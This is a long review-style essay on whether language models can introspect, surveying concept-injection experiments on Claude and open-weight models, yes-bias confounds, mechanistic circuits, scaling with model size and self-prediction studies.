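In pre-training, a model learns to predict text written by people and sometimes by other models. To predict how a writer will finish a sentence, it needs to model that writer well. Reading its own activations would not obviously help, because they may work very differently from the writer's mind. The training text includes descriptions of thoughts, but a model can learn to imitate these without reading its own activations.

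Preference training rewards answers that people like. A model that can tell when it is unsure may make up fewer facts, but estimating uncertainty requires far less than a general ability to observe its own states. The best case that training directly rewards introspection comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where the model works with its own text and could benefit from noticing that an approach is failing. But it could usually notice this by rereading what it has written.

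Even if training taught a model to observe one kind of state, the skill might not extend to others, just as an animal that evolved to tell day from night would not automatically see colours. The skill also might not show up in the model's answers. Nearly all the first-person sentences in its training text are about someone else, so training has done little to connect the word "I" with the model's own activations.

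One reply is that introspection could arise as a by-product of training. David Cox, a vice president at IBM Research, told Brodsky that he was "not entirely surprised" that a model can monitor its own processing to some extent, insofar as this helps with the task it is learning. Detecting anomalies may well be one such skill, because people correct slips in their writing, and a model that detects a slip can better predict the correction.

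Transformer also cites an argument from the pseudonymous researcher Janus that the design of language models could allow introspection. Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones as well as up through the layers, which in principle gives a model access to its own earlier states. The J-space may be a precedent, since Anthropic says these reportable patterns emerged during training without anyone designing them.

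These replies show that introspection could arise without a direct reward, but not that it has. The design argument applies to every model built in the same way, including those that answer "no", so it cannot explain why Claude would differ from them. The weakness of the by-product argument is that if a general skill at noticing anomalies explains the results, the model may never have represented a thought as its own.

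Lindsey himself told VentureBeat that he did not expect models to have the ability without explicit training, and that for every result in the paper he knows some "boring linear algebra mechanism" that could produce it. The argument from incentives therefore justifies initial doubt, which evidence about the mechanism could overcome. The argument does not apply to models that developers deliberately train to introspect, because that training would supply the missing incentive. Lindsey expects that such training could greatly improve performance.

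### Why outsiders could not check Claude

Further experiments on Claude could resolve some of these disagreements, but outside researchers cannot run them on their own. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that models such as Claude and GPT are available only through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. Customers cannot record or inject concept vectors through it.

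Where a developer permits prefilling, a customer could still insert the word "bread" into a model's response and see whether the model says the word was unintended. Without the injection, however, the customer could not tell whether the model's answer depended on its earlier activations or only on the text of the conversation.

Lindsey told VentureBeat that he hoped more people would test their own models for introspection. Researchers outside the companies had to use open-weight models, usually smaller ones, which often answered "no" when asked about injections. Those answers proved hard to interpret, because *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections even though its activations contained clear signs of detection.

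The dispute over capability grew out of this difference in access. Someone who believes the Claude results can say that a small open model failed because it isn't capable enough, and if a sceptic explains an open model's success without introspection, the same person can say that Claude works differently. Either answer could be right, but if both are accepted, no outside evidence can count against the claim about Claude.

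But open models are not far behind in general ability. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one widely used index in September 2026 were closed, but the next four were open, and open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. The Claude models in Lindsey's paper all date from before October 2025. If that lag held, open models of similar general ability have existed since about early 2026, and anyone with enough computing power can inject concepts into them. If those models also fail, that would be evidence that the cause is differences in training rather than a lack of general capability.

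## Are the models detecting their own states or reacting to a disturbance?

Adding a concept vector to a model can introduce a concept, but it may also give the later layers activations unlike any they processed in training, which could make all of the model's answers less reliable. If the model then says that it detects an injected thought, it may have noticed the thought, or the disturbance may have made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In the year after Lindsey's paper, several researchers designed experiments on open-weight models to distinguish these possibilities.

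### Does an injection weaken every "no"?

Victor Godet, a physicist in Paris, argued in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025) that the models are reacting to a disturbance. He asked Mistral-Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, whether it detected an injected thought, and told it to answer only yes or no. It always said "no" without an injection, but sometimes said "yes" when he injected the "all caps" vector. Random vectors had a similar effect. The injection also sometimes made the model say "yes" when he asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

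Counting "yes" answers can miss this effect, so Godet measured the logits, the scores that the software turns into probabilities. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If these are the only two answers available, then:

probability of "yes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 4 to d on every question. If d was −5, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.7% to 27%, and an experimenter who counts answers sees the change. If d was −12, the probability rises from 0.0006% to 0.03%, and the experimenter sees no change. Lindsey counted answers when he checked that injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions.

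As Godet increased the injection strength in Mistral-Small, d rose in much the same way on both questions, and it varied in the same way across layers. At a strength of about 6, the model said "yes" to the question about injected thoughts and "no" to the one about arithmetic. It would have passed Lindsey's check, even though the injection was affecting its answers to both questions alike. Godet argues that the injection confuses the model and so weakens its preference between the two answers. If the model starts with a firm "no", this makes "yes" more likely. He saw the same pattern in smaller Qwen and Llama models, but he says his experiments have no bearing on larger ones.

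One reader repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using Lindsey's method to make the vectors. With the "sandwich" vector, the answer about injected thoughts changed at strengths that did not change the control answer. With the "water" vector, the two answers changed much more closely together. The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, showed the "sandwich" pattern more often. Godet's plots cover a single vector, so they may not be typical of other concepts.

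Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* is a much larger study, with 50 concepts and 14 open-weight models from five families. Sridharan measured how much each injection raised d on the detection question and subtracted the rise on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The average difference was 0.013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual models varied widely, from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

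Sridharan then reversed the questions, so that the correct answer without an injection was "yes". If injections simply favoured "yes", the answer to "Is the Earth round?" should have become a firmer "yes". If they weaken every firm answer, it should have moved towards "no", and in several models it did. Other models did not fit this pattern. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, injections raised the probability of "yes" to the question "Was this a control trial?", whereas a model that detects injections should move towards "no". Across all the questions, though, the original value of d largely predicted how far an answer moved and in which direction.

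That finding complicates the comparison between detection and factual questions. If an injection halves d, a question that starts at −4 moves by 2, and one that starts at −12 moves by 6. A question about an obvious falsehood could therefore move further than the detection question just because the model's initial "no" was firmer, which could hide a real detection signal. A fairer control question would start from the same d as the detection question.

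A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection*, the Qwen study mentioned in the previous section, raised another problem in a reply to Sridharan. Sridharan left the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise to the answer itself. *Latent Introspection* injected the concept into an earlier part of the conversation and switched the injection off before the model replied. The same criticism applies to Lindsey's main experiment, where the injection also continued during the reply.

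Evidence from two much larger models also counts against a general drift towards "yes". In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They estimated how strongly the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no", using trials in which the models went on to deny an injection. Injections made the middle layers favour "yes" more on the detection question but substantially less on simple questions with an obvious "no" answer.

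Lederman and Mahowald did find a narrower bias on questions worded like the detection prompt. They asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and said "yes" about the cow in 16.3% of coherent replies. At layers where the problem was small, Qwen still reported injected thoughts more often than it gave any of the absurd answers, so they conclude that it does detect injections there. The raw detection rate probably overstates how well it detects them.

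### Pointing to the altered sentence

Godet's next experiment, in *Introspection via localization* (2025), asked a model to locate an injected concept rather than answer yes or no. He showed the model five ordinary sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and injected a concept at the tokens of one of them. He also wrote the start of the model's reply, which said that it detected an injected thought in one of the sentences, so the model only had to supply the sentence number.

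Godet injected the same vector into each of the five sentences in a set in turn, so a vector that always pushed the model towards "3" would be right only 20% of the time. Guessing would give the same score, and garbled output would do no better. When Godet injected at the 18th of Gemma3-27B's 62 layers, the model chose the right sentence in 98% of 50 predictions. He had not expected this to work in such small models, and he wrote that the result changed his mind considerably. He now suspects that the models can detect injections but are unwilling to say so.

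Godet tested whether the vectors simply mark a sentence as the answer to any question about the list. When he asked "Which sentence do you prefer?", accuracy fell to chance. A more serious objection comes from another reader's control, in which Qwen 2.5 14B picked out the injected sentence at least as well when asked which sentence was abstract as when asked about injected thoughts. Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may well encode abstractness.

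Godet takes this result as further evidence of introspection, since an injected thought would plausibly seem more abstract or stand out. But the injection may just have changed what the sentence meant to the model, which then picked it out as it might pick out an odd sentence in ordinary text. This reading fits the finding that localisation worked when Godet injected the vector in early layers, before the model had done most of its processing of the sentence. His experiment shows that a tendency to say "yes" cannot explain everything, but it doesn't show that the model recognises that the change happened inside itself.

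### Can the injection produce the report directly?

An injection might also cause a model to report its state correctly without the report depending on that state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In an introspection experiment, researchers intervene on a state inside the model and check whether its report changes too. They hope the intervention changes the report by changing the state, but in causal bypassing it changes the report by some other route.

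The models that Betley and colleagues trained to take risks may be an example. If training taught them the self-description separately from the tendency, the description would be accurate but might not change if the tendency did. Morris and Plunkett consider this important for safety because training cannot give a model correct descriptions of itself for every situation. A report that depends on the model's current state is more likely to stay accurate in a new situation.

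Identification is highly vulnerable to causal bypassing, because the vector for "bread" can make the model say the word without introspection. Detection is harder to explain this way, because neither "bread" nor "all caps" is related to receiving an injection. The vector has no obvious way to produce the sentence "I detect an injected thought" except by altering the model's processing in a way that the model then detects. Morris and Plunkett therefore initially described Lindsey's experiment as the only one they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing.

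A reader replied that the model might say "yes" only as a way to bring up the concept, like a playwright who would win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The playwright could write a scene where a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and the patient reports seeing an aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their article accepting that detection might not avoid the problem after all.

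Lindsey's control for this possibility, described earlier, hardly changed the success rate. One prompt in Macar and colleagues' *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) was a stronger test. It promised the model a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, without false positives. If they had been saying "yes" only to bring up a concept, the penalty should have stopped them.

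Morris and Plunkett also proposed asking the model about a concept other than the injected one. If injecting "bread" only makes a model inclined to talk about bread, it should do little to make the model claim to detect a thought about oceans. Sridharan ran a version of this test, asking models whether they detected a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", and allowing only a one-word answer. Sridharan injected either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". Both injections pushed the models towards "yes", and the difference between them was not statistically significant in any of the 14 models.

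The models had to answer in one word and could not mention the concept, so the playwright explanation does not account for this push towards "yes". The result is still evidence against the models reading the content of the injected thought, because a model that knew the thought was about masquerades should have denied that it was about oceans.

### Noticing that something is odd, but not what

If models can detect an injection without identifying its content, their wrong guesses should have little to do with the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither gave a false positive in a few dozen control trials. Both were much worse at naming the concept, with at most 13.9% correct for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer.

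A model with partial access to an injected concept's content should sometimes guess a related word, such as "cake" for "bread". But 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Apple" makes up only about 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles. When simply told to name a word, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so the word seems to be something like its default. Llama had no such default, so its frequent "apple" guesses remain unexplained. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

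Wrong guesses cannot show that the correct answers were also independent of the content, because a model that sometimes uses the content and otherwise gives a default answer would make the same mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for ways to change identification without changing detection as much.

In one experiment they replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model had apparently said "Bread." for no reason before the test question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4. In the control trials, the odd word alone did not lead either model to report an injection. In another experiment they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen then named the correct concept far less often, but its detection rate did not fall in the same way. Correct names also tended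 to appear later in a reply than wrong ones, as would happen if the vector gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models have a real internal signal that something is unusual, and then find a concept by other means. They compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds but make up what it was. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, Lindsey's requirement that the model name the correct concept makes his test stricter but not better evidence of introspection, because a model that passed would detect only that something was unusual and then produce a word that the vector supplied.

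The researcher from *Latent Introspection* who replied to Sridharan disagrees. In that study the injection was off by the time the model answered, so the researcher thinks the model could plausibly name the injected concept only by introspecting on its earlier states. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could still have raised the probability of the correct word without the model recognising anything. When a model reads the word "bread" in a prompt, later positions draw on the states stored at that word. They could draw on an altered state in the same way, which would make the model more likely to produce "bread". The name would then come from inside the model, but the model need not have noticed a thought about bread.

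### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

A model that can only sense that something is unusual could react to odd text as well as to altered activations. Each of Lindsey's trials contained either an injection or nothing unusual, so a model could pass by noticing any irregularity. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They then described the injection experiment and asked the model what it detected.

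The question had two versions. One let the model choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, as Lindsey's prompt did. The other also let the model answer that someone had manipulated the text.

| Model | Two possible answers | Three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Detects injections with very few false positives, but often reports gaslighting as an injection | Scores near chance and chooses "injection" too often |
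| Qwen3-32B | Shows the same pattern | Strongly prefers to say that nothing happened |
| Gemma-3-27B | Largely reproduces Lindsey's result | Fails to separate the two interventions |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports any intervention | Fails |

When choosing between two answers, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections far more often than Claude had. Singh and colleagues point out that if this score measured introspection, Llama would rank well above Claude. Llama's mistakes on the gaslight trials suggest that it was responding to something less specific.

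Those mistakes alone are not very damaging. The prompt had described the model as obsessed with a concept, so an injected thought may have seemed the better of the two available answers. The version with three answers is more informative because it included the correct one and the models still failed. They may have failed because they could not tell the two interventions apart, or because they did not understand how a thought in their activations would differ from an instruction to have one.

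Singh and colleagues write that a model could monitor the content of its own states without knowing where that content came from, much as a person can have a song in mind without remembering where they heard it. A model could also learn to recognise the typical marks of an injection without monitoring anything. Their result therefore shows that success in Lindsey's test is not enough to establish introspection, at least for the open-weight models they examined, but it does not show that those models lack it. Claude might do better, since Opus 4.1 could name an injected thought and also repeat the sentence in front of it, but Lindsey never asked it to classify the source of an oddity.

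The text in a concept injection test does not reveal the answer, but Singh and colleagues found that in some other tests of introspection it can. In one, earlier researchers sorted sentences about moral and immoral acts into two groups according to a model's own activations, gave the model some examples, and asked it to predict the group of a new sentence. The model did well, but probably by working out the moral difference from the text rather than by reading its activations. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the more common group.

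### The circuit behind the answer in Gemma3-27B

Singh and colleagues call for evidence about mechanism and cite Macar and colleagues' work as a first step towards it. Macar and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62. They began with another form of the yes-bias objection, that some concept vectors might happen to point partly towards "yes" and the model might seem to detect exactly those concepts.

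To test this, the researchers divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. The average difference between the two groups' vectors gives a single direction in the activations. If only that direction mattered, exchanging the part of each vector along it between the groups should have reversed the results. The exchange reduced detection in the first group from 66.1% to 39.0%. But detection also fell, to 44.4%, when the researchers kept this part and exchanged everything else, so the rest of the vector mattered almost as much.

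They then took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected first A minus B and then B minus A. These vectors point in opposite directions, so if one pushed the model towards "yes" along a single direction, the other would push it towards "no". Yet the model detected both in 23.3% of pairs from the well-detected group. This fits Lindsey's finding that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones, and it suggests that the model responds to departures from normal in many directions.

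To trace the calculation, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, tools that break down what a layer computes into many separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. They found a process with two stages:

- **Evidence carriers.** Features in the layers just after the injection become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds to its own preferred direction. Some relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to general patterns such as interjections.
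- **Gates.** Features in later layers promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and the evidence carriers suppress them. Once the gates are quiet, the model no longer defaults to "No" and can report a detection.

The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they left the injection in place but reset the most important gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their values during an injection without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference, so the decision depends on removing support for "No" rather than adding support for "Yes".

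The gates mattered much less for naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim of detection and let it finish the sentence, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%. Macar and colleagues conclude that naming the concept mostly relies on other mechanisms in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results from different models.

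These experiments rule out the simplest versions of the yes-bias objection for Gemma3-27B. Its detections depend on a chain of internal steps that starts with the altered activations, not on a single push towards "yes". The model therefore detects that its own activations are unusual, which is close to the anomaly detector that Lindsey had suggested. The researchers found that the gates' typical response was much weaker in the base model, so post-training seems to have developed it.

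The circuit does not show that the model represents its state as a state of its own. Many different evidence carriers feed into the same gates, which signal whether to keep saying "no". The threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined would have much the same effect. Many of the gates are also active when text contains a negative answer to any kind of question. They may belong to a general mechanism for saying "no", which an injection happens to disrupt. If so, that mechanism might also explain some of the drift that Godet and Sridharan measured on unrelated questions.

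The false detections in the opposite experiment are weaker evidence against introspection than they may appear, because a mechanism can detect real states even if it can also be triggered artificially. It would be more informative to know whether the gates respond to unusual states that arise without an injection, and whether they respond to Singh and colleagues' gaslight prompt as they do to an injection. If they responded the same way to both, that would explain why Gemma failed the test with three answers.

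### Re-tests on many models

Most of these objections come from experiments on a few models, each with its own prompts and settings. For a December 2026 review, Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how correct answers relate to a model's tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He concludes that these explanations can account for much of the apparent access to internal states and generally weaken the case for introspection, although definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

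His conclusion depends partly on his initial doubt that current training produces introspection, so an alternative that explains much of the evidence is enough to persuade him. Someone who thought that training probably does produce introspection could accept all his results and still count the detections that the alternative doesn't explain as evidence of introspection.

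## Do more capable models introspect better?

There is good support for the capability explanation, that small models fail because they cannot represent or read out their own states. To detect an injection, a model has to register that a pattern does not fit its context, and a model that understands the context better can better judge what belongs there. Other kinds of self-knowledge also seem to improve with size. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited by Macar and colleagues, found that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their own answers are correct. In Lindsey's experiments, the two most capable Claude models did best.

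Introspection scores rise with model size in several model families, as we would expect if capability explained the results. But models of almost the same size can score very differently, which suggests that something else matters at least as much.

### Nine Claude models

Lindsey compared nine assistant models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, each at its own best layer and injection strength. All had a false positive rate of essentially zero, so they differed in how often they detected and named the injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time. The others scored lower, and their ranking had little to do with their general ability.

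Some of that disorder may be noise. Lindsey used 50 concepts. With 50 trials and a true success rate of 5%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank models that succeed 3%, 5% and 8% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with either a gradual rise with capability or a sudden jump at Opus 4.

Two other comparisons in the same paper hold general ability closer to constant. Each helpful-only variant has the same base model as a released assistant and differs only in post-training. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections significantly more often than they raised false alarms, although none of the three is from the most capable generation.

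Lindsey also tested some base models. They had fairly high false positive rates, and none scored above zero after he subtracted false positives. Pre-training supplies most of what a model knows, so this is some evidence against the view that general ability is sufficient for introspection. It is not decisive, because a base model may fail just by not treating the prompt as a question to answer.

Lindsey finished these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his comparison doesn't include that model or any later one. Testing them might have shown whether the high scores of Opus 4 and 4.1 were the start of a trend.

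### Large open models

Lederman and Mahowald tested two very large open-weight models, and the larger one did worse. Llama 3.1 405B detected fewer injections at its best layer than Qwen3-235B, even though Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token and Qwen uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion.

This does not refute the capability explanation, because parameter count is a poor measure of ability across families. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and newer models are usually more capable at the same size. The two models also needed different injection strengths, and Llama's replies became incoherent more readily under injections strong enough to be effective. Detection rates depended more on the injection layer than on the model, ranging across layers from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama.

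Macar and colleagues found the opposite order in another pair, with Qwen3-235B detecting more injections than Gemma3-27B. Despite Qwen's greater size, both models' performance depended on the prompt. Both detected injections at moderate rates without false positives when the prompt used Lindsey's wording, and when it included a warning that injections were rare and an instruction to be conservative. Both did worse when the prompt left out the explanation of injections, or when it included hints that an injected thought might feel like a word on the tip of the tongue.

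Gemma and Qwen did differ on one prompt. When the researchers required an answer in the form "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma's detection rate dropped but Qwen's did not. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models. It could also mean that smaller models have more trouble following a strict format while doing something else. Many experiments on small models ask for a one-word answer, so they may underestimate those models for a reason unrelated to introspection.

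Models of nearly equal size can also score very differently. Macar and colleagues measured discrimination as the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Gemma3-27B scored 38.2 points. The slightly larger Olmo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 points just before preference training and 9.8 points after it, although its size had not changed.

### Why yes-or-no questions fail in small models

For models below about 10 billion parameters, the first problem is finding a measure of introspection that works. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed that a simple detection question can badly mislead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept at that sentence's tokens, and asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it had detected an injected thought there.

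The researchers recorded the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the same quantity d that Godet used. Without an injection, d averaged −3.96, which corresponds to a 1.9% chance of "yes". They counted a trial as a detection if the injection raised d above this value, so a model would score about 50% if injections had no average effect on d. With the strongest injection at the first layer, Llama scored 97.3%.

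The apparent detections behind the 97.3% score came entirely from the general drift towards "yes" described in the previous section. At the setting that produced that score, the injections raised d by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions like those in Lindsey's control. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01.

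The drift toward "yes" occurred only with injections in early layers. From the ninth layer on, injections made "yes" slightly less likely on both kinds of question. Testing only late layers would have shown neither a yes-bias nor detection.

Even after the largest shift, d was about −0.77, which corresponds to a 32% chance of "yes". In an average trial, "no" would still have been the more likely answer, and someone reading the transcripts might have concluded that nothing had changed inside the model.

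Hahami and colleagues suggest that introspection may require a larger model, or that small models need stricter tests. In a later paper they write that the problem "was not present" in the large Claude models. The evidence for that is weaker than this wording implies, because Lindsey counted Claude's answers, and the logits can drift without changing the count.

### Two measures that cancel the drift

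Hahami and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with two tasks in which the model chooses between numbered sentences. A general shift towards answering "yes" would not by itself make the model more likely to choose one number over another.

- **Localisation.** This is Godet's test of finding the altered sentence, with ten sentences instead of five, so chance is 10%.
- **Strength comparison.** The researchers inject the same concept into two sentences, for example at strength 3 in one and 7 in the other, and ask which sentence has the stronger injected thought. They then swap the strengths. A preference for the first or second sentence therefore cancels out, and chance is 50%.

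The same 8-billion-parameter model did well on these tasks. It located the altered sentence with up to 88% accuracy. It also picked the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, reached at the best layer with strengths 3 and 7. Accuracy was generally lower when the strengths were closer together, at 3 and 5. The answers thus varied with the size of the disturbance, which an all-or-nothing alarm would not explain.

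Both abilities depended on early injections. Localisation fell to chance for injections after about the eighth layer, and strength comparison averaged 47% for those from the fifteenth layer on. Hahami and colleagues found that attention heads, which carry information between tokens, respond to injections at every depth. They propose that the model needs enough remaining layers to turn this response into an answer before its ordinary processing dampens the injection's effect.

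These scores are hard to compare with Claude's because they depend on early layers. Opus 4.1 was best at reporting thoughts injected two thirds of the way through its layers, a depth at which Llama-3.1-8B could do neither task. The two models may be using different mechanisms. The tasks also remove the yes-bias but not every shortcut. A sentence with altered activations may stand out, and a more strongly altered sentence may stand out more, as Godet's localisation experiments suggested. The tasks measure sensitivity to an internal change, which could come from introspection or from a shortcut like this.

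### From 1 billion to 26 billion parameters

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) make the broadest comparison across model sizes using these measures. They tested three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three of Google's newer Gemma 4 models, with about 2, 4 and 26 billion. They used 1,000 concept vectors, half for concrete nouns and half for abstract contrasts such as cooperation versus competition. For each model, they tried every third layer and six injection strengths.

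Llama 1B did no better than chance (20%) at identifying which of five sentences contained the injection, even at its best setting. Llama 3B reached about 65% and Llama 8B about 88%. When comparing the strength of injected abstract concepts, the three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspection appears reliably at 2 to 3 billion parameters and then generally increases with size, though not at every step.

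These are peak scores, and the rise looks much smaller in the averages. Before they tried to train the Llama models to introspect, the researchers measured them again with ten sentences and averaged over all layers and strengths:

| Model | Average localisation (chance 10%) | Best localisation | Average strength comparison (chance 50%) | Best strength comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 30.2% | 49.9% |
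| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 100% | 44.1% | 100% |

The gap between 1B and 3B remains large at the best settings. Between 3B and 8B, the best scores are identical and the averages differ by less than three points. The evidence is therefore stronger for a threshold between 1 and 3 billion parameters than for steady improvement beyond it.

Average scores are also flawed, because they include many settings at which no injection could work. The researchers scaled every concept vector to the same length before multiplying it by the injection strength, but the typical size of activations differs between models and layers. A strength of 5 may therefore severely disturb one model or layer and barely affect another. A difference in average scores may partly reflect how many of the tested settings happened to suit each model.

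The low averages for strength comparison are also odd because a model that ignored the injections should score 50%, since each sentence gets the stronger injection in turn. At 30.2%, Llama 1B must have chosen the sentence with the weaker injection more often than the other, unless the scoring also counted answers other than 1 or 2 as wrong. If it did prefer the weaker injection, its activations carried information about strength but its answers used that information backwards, which would be a different failure from having no information.

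The paper also repeats the comparison between detection and factual questions on Llama 8B, but interprets the result in two contradictory ways. The main text treats the correlation of 0.999 as proof that yes-or-no detection is confounded. An appendix on a control that asks whether 1+1=3 treats the same correlation as proof that the detections are genuine. The main text's interpretation is better, because a shift that also affects answers to an arithmetic question is not specific to injected thoughts.

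### Six sizes of Qwen2.5

A separate project ran a test like Lindsey's on six Qwen2.5 assistants, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, using four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean) and 24,600 trials. The prompt asked whether the model noticed anything unusual about its processing, and an automated judge decided whether the reply showed awareness of the injected concept. Refusing to engage with the question counted as a failure on both injected and control trials.

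| Model size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected trials passed | 21.5% | 26.1% | 33.9% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| Control trials failed | 56.2% | 38.9% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 64.6% |
| Score (passed minus failed) | −34.8 | −12.8 | +28.4 | +31.3 | +41.1 | −48.8 |
| Refusals | 19.8% | 19.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 43.9% |

Up to 14B, scores rise with model size, as the capability explanation predicts, and they again change from negative to positive between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Most of the improvement comes from fewer failures on control trials, where the correct answer is that nothing unusual is happening. Between 0.5B and 14B, control failures dropped from 56.2% to 1.4%, while the share of injected trials that the models passed only doubled.

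The score drops sharply at 32B because the model often refused, replying to about 65% of control trials with some version of "an AI has no thoughts or feelings." When it didn't refuse, it almost never gave a false alarm, and its score excluding refusals was +20.0. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming version of the same size, never refused and had the highest score of all, +58.5.

Excluding refusals does not make the comparison fair, because the injection affects which trials remain. The 32B model refused far more often on control trials than on injected ones, and at the highest injection strength it stopped refusing on injected trials altogether. The project also applied the exclusion inconsistently. It excluded refusals for the 1.5B model, which raised its score to +13.2, but not for the 0.5B model, which refused at almost the same rate.

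The score also varied by concept, averaging about 66 points for silence and 17 for ocean across the 3B, 7B and 14B models. When a model is asked to describe its processing, an injection can easily make it mention quiet and stillness without first noticing anything. Lindsey's prompt guards against this better because it asks the model to report whether it detects a concept before naming it.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

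Before anyone injected concepts, researchers had argued about introspection and training in the context of self-prediction. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and asked it to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, presents the argument that the first model seems to have had information that its behaviour alone did not reveal.

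Song, Hu and Mahowald reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A language model gives every sentence a probability. If it gives one sentence a much higher probability than a slightly altered version, the difference shows what it has learned about grammar. The researchers also asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The answers from the open models they tested did not.

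These two studies can't show whether model size explains their different results, because training and task also varied. Binder and colleagues' models were large, while Lederman and Mahowald describe the negative finding as concerning "some (smaller) models". But the large models had also been trained in self-prediction, and the open models had not. The tasks differed too, as the large models predicted their own choices and the open models judged grammar.

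Testing large models without the special training, and small models with it, would separate the effects of size and training. *Me, Myself, and π* provides some evidence on large models using Introspect-Bench, a set of tasks meant to separate self-modelling from what an outsider could infer. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies after ordinary training, which counts against the idea that the advantage requires special training. However, performance did not carry over simply from one model or task to another, so the benchmark does not support a single scale of introspective ability that rises with capability.

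Raw accuracy at self-prediction is a poor guide to introspection because more capable models are better at predicting all sorts of things, including other models. Song and colleagues define privileged access by comparing a model with an outsider that uses no more computation than the model does, so a larger model allows the outsider more computation too. If both improve equally as models grow, self-prediction accuracy rises without any increase in privileged access. The relevant measure is therefore how the gap between the model's accuracy and the outsider's changes with model size.

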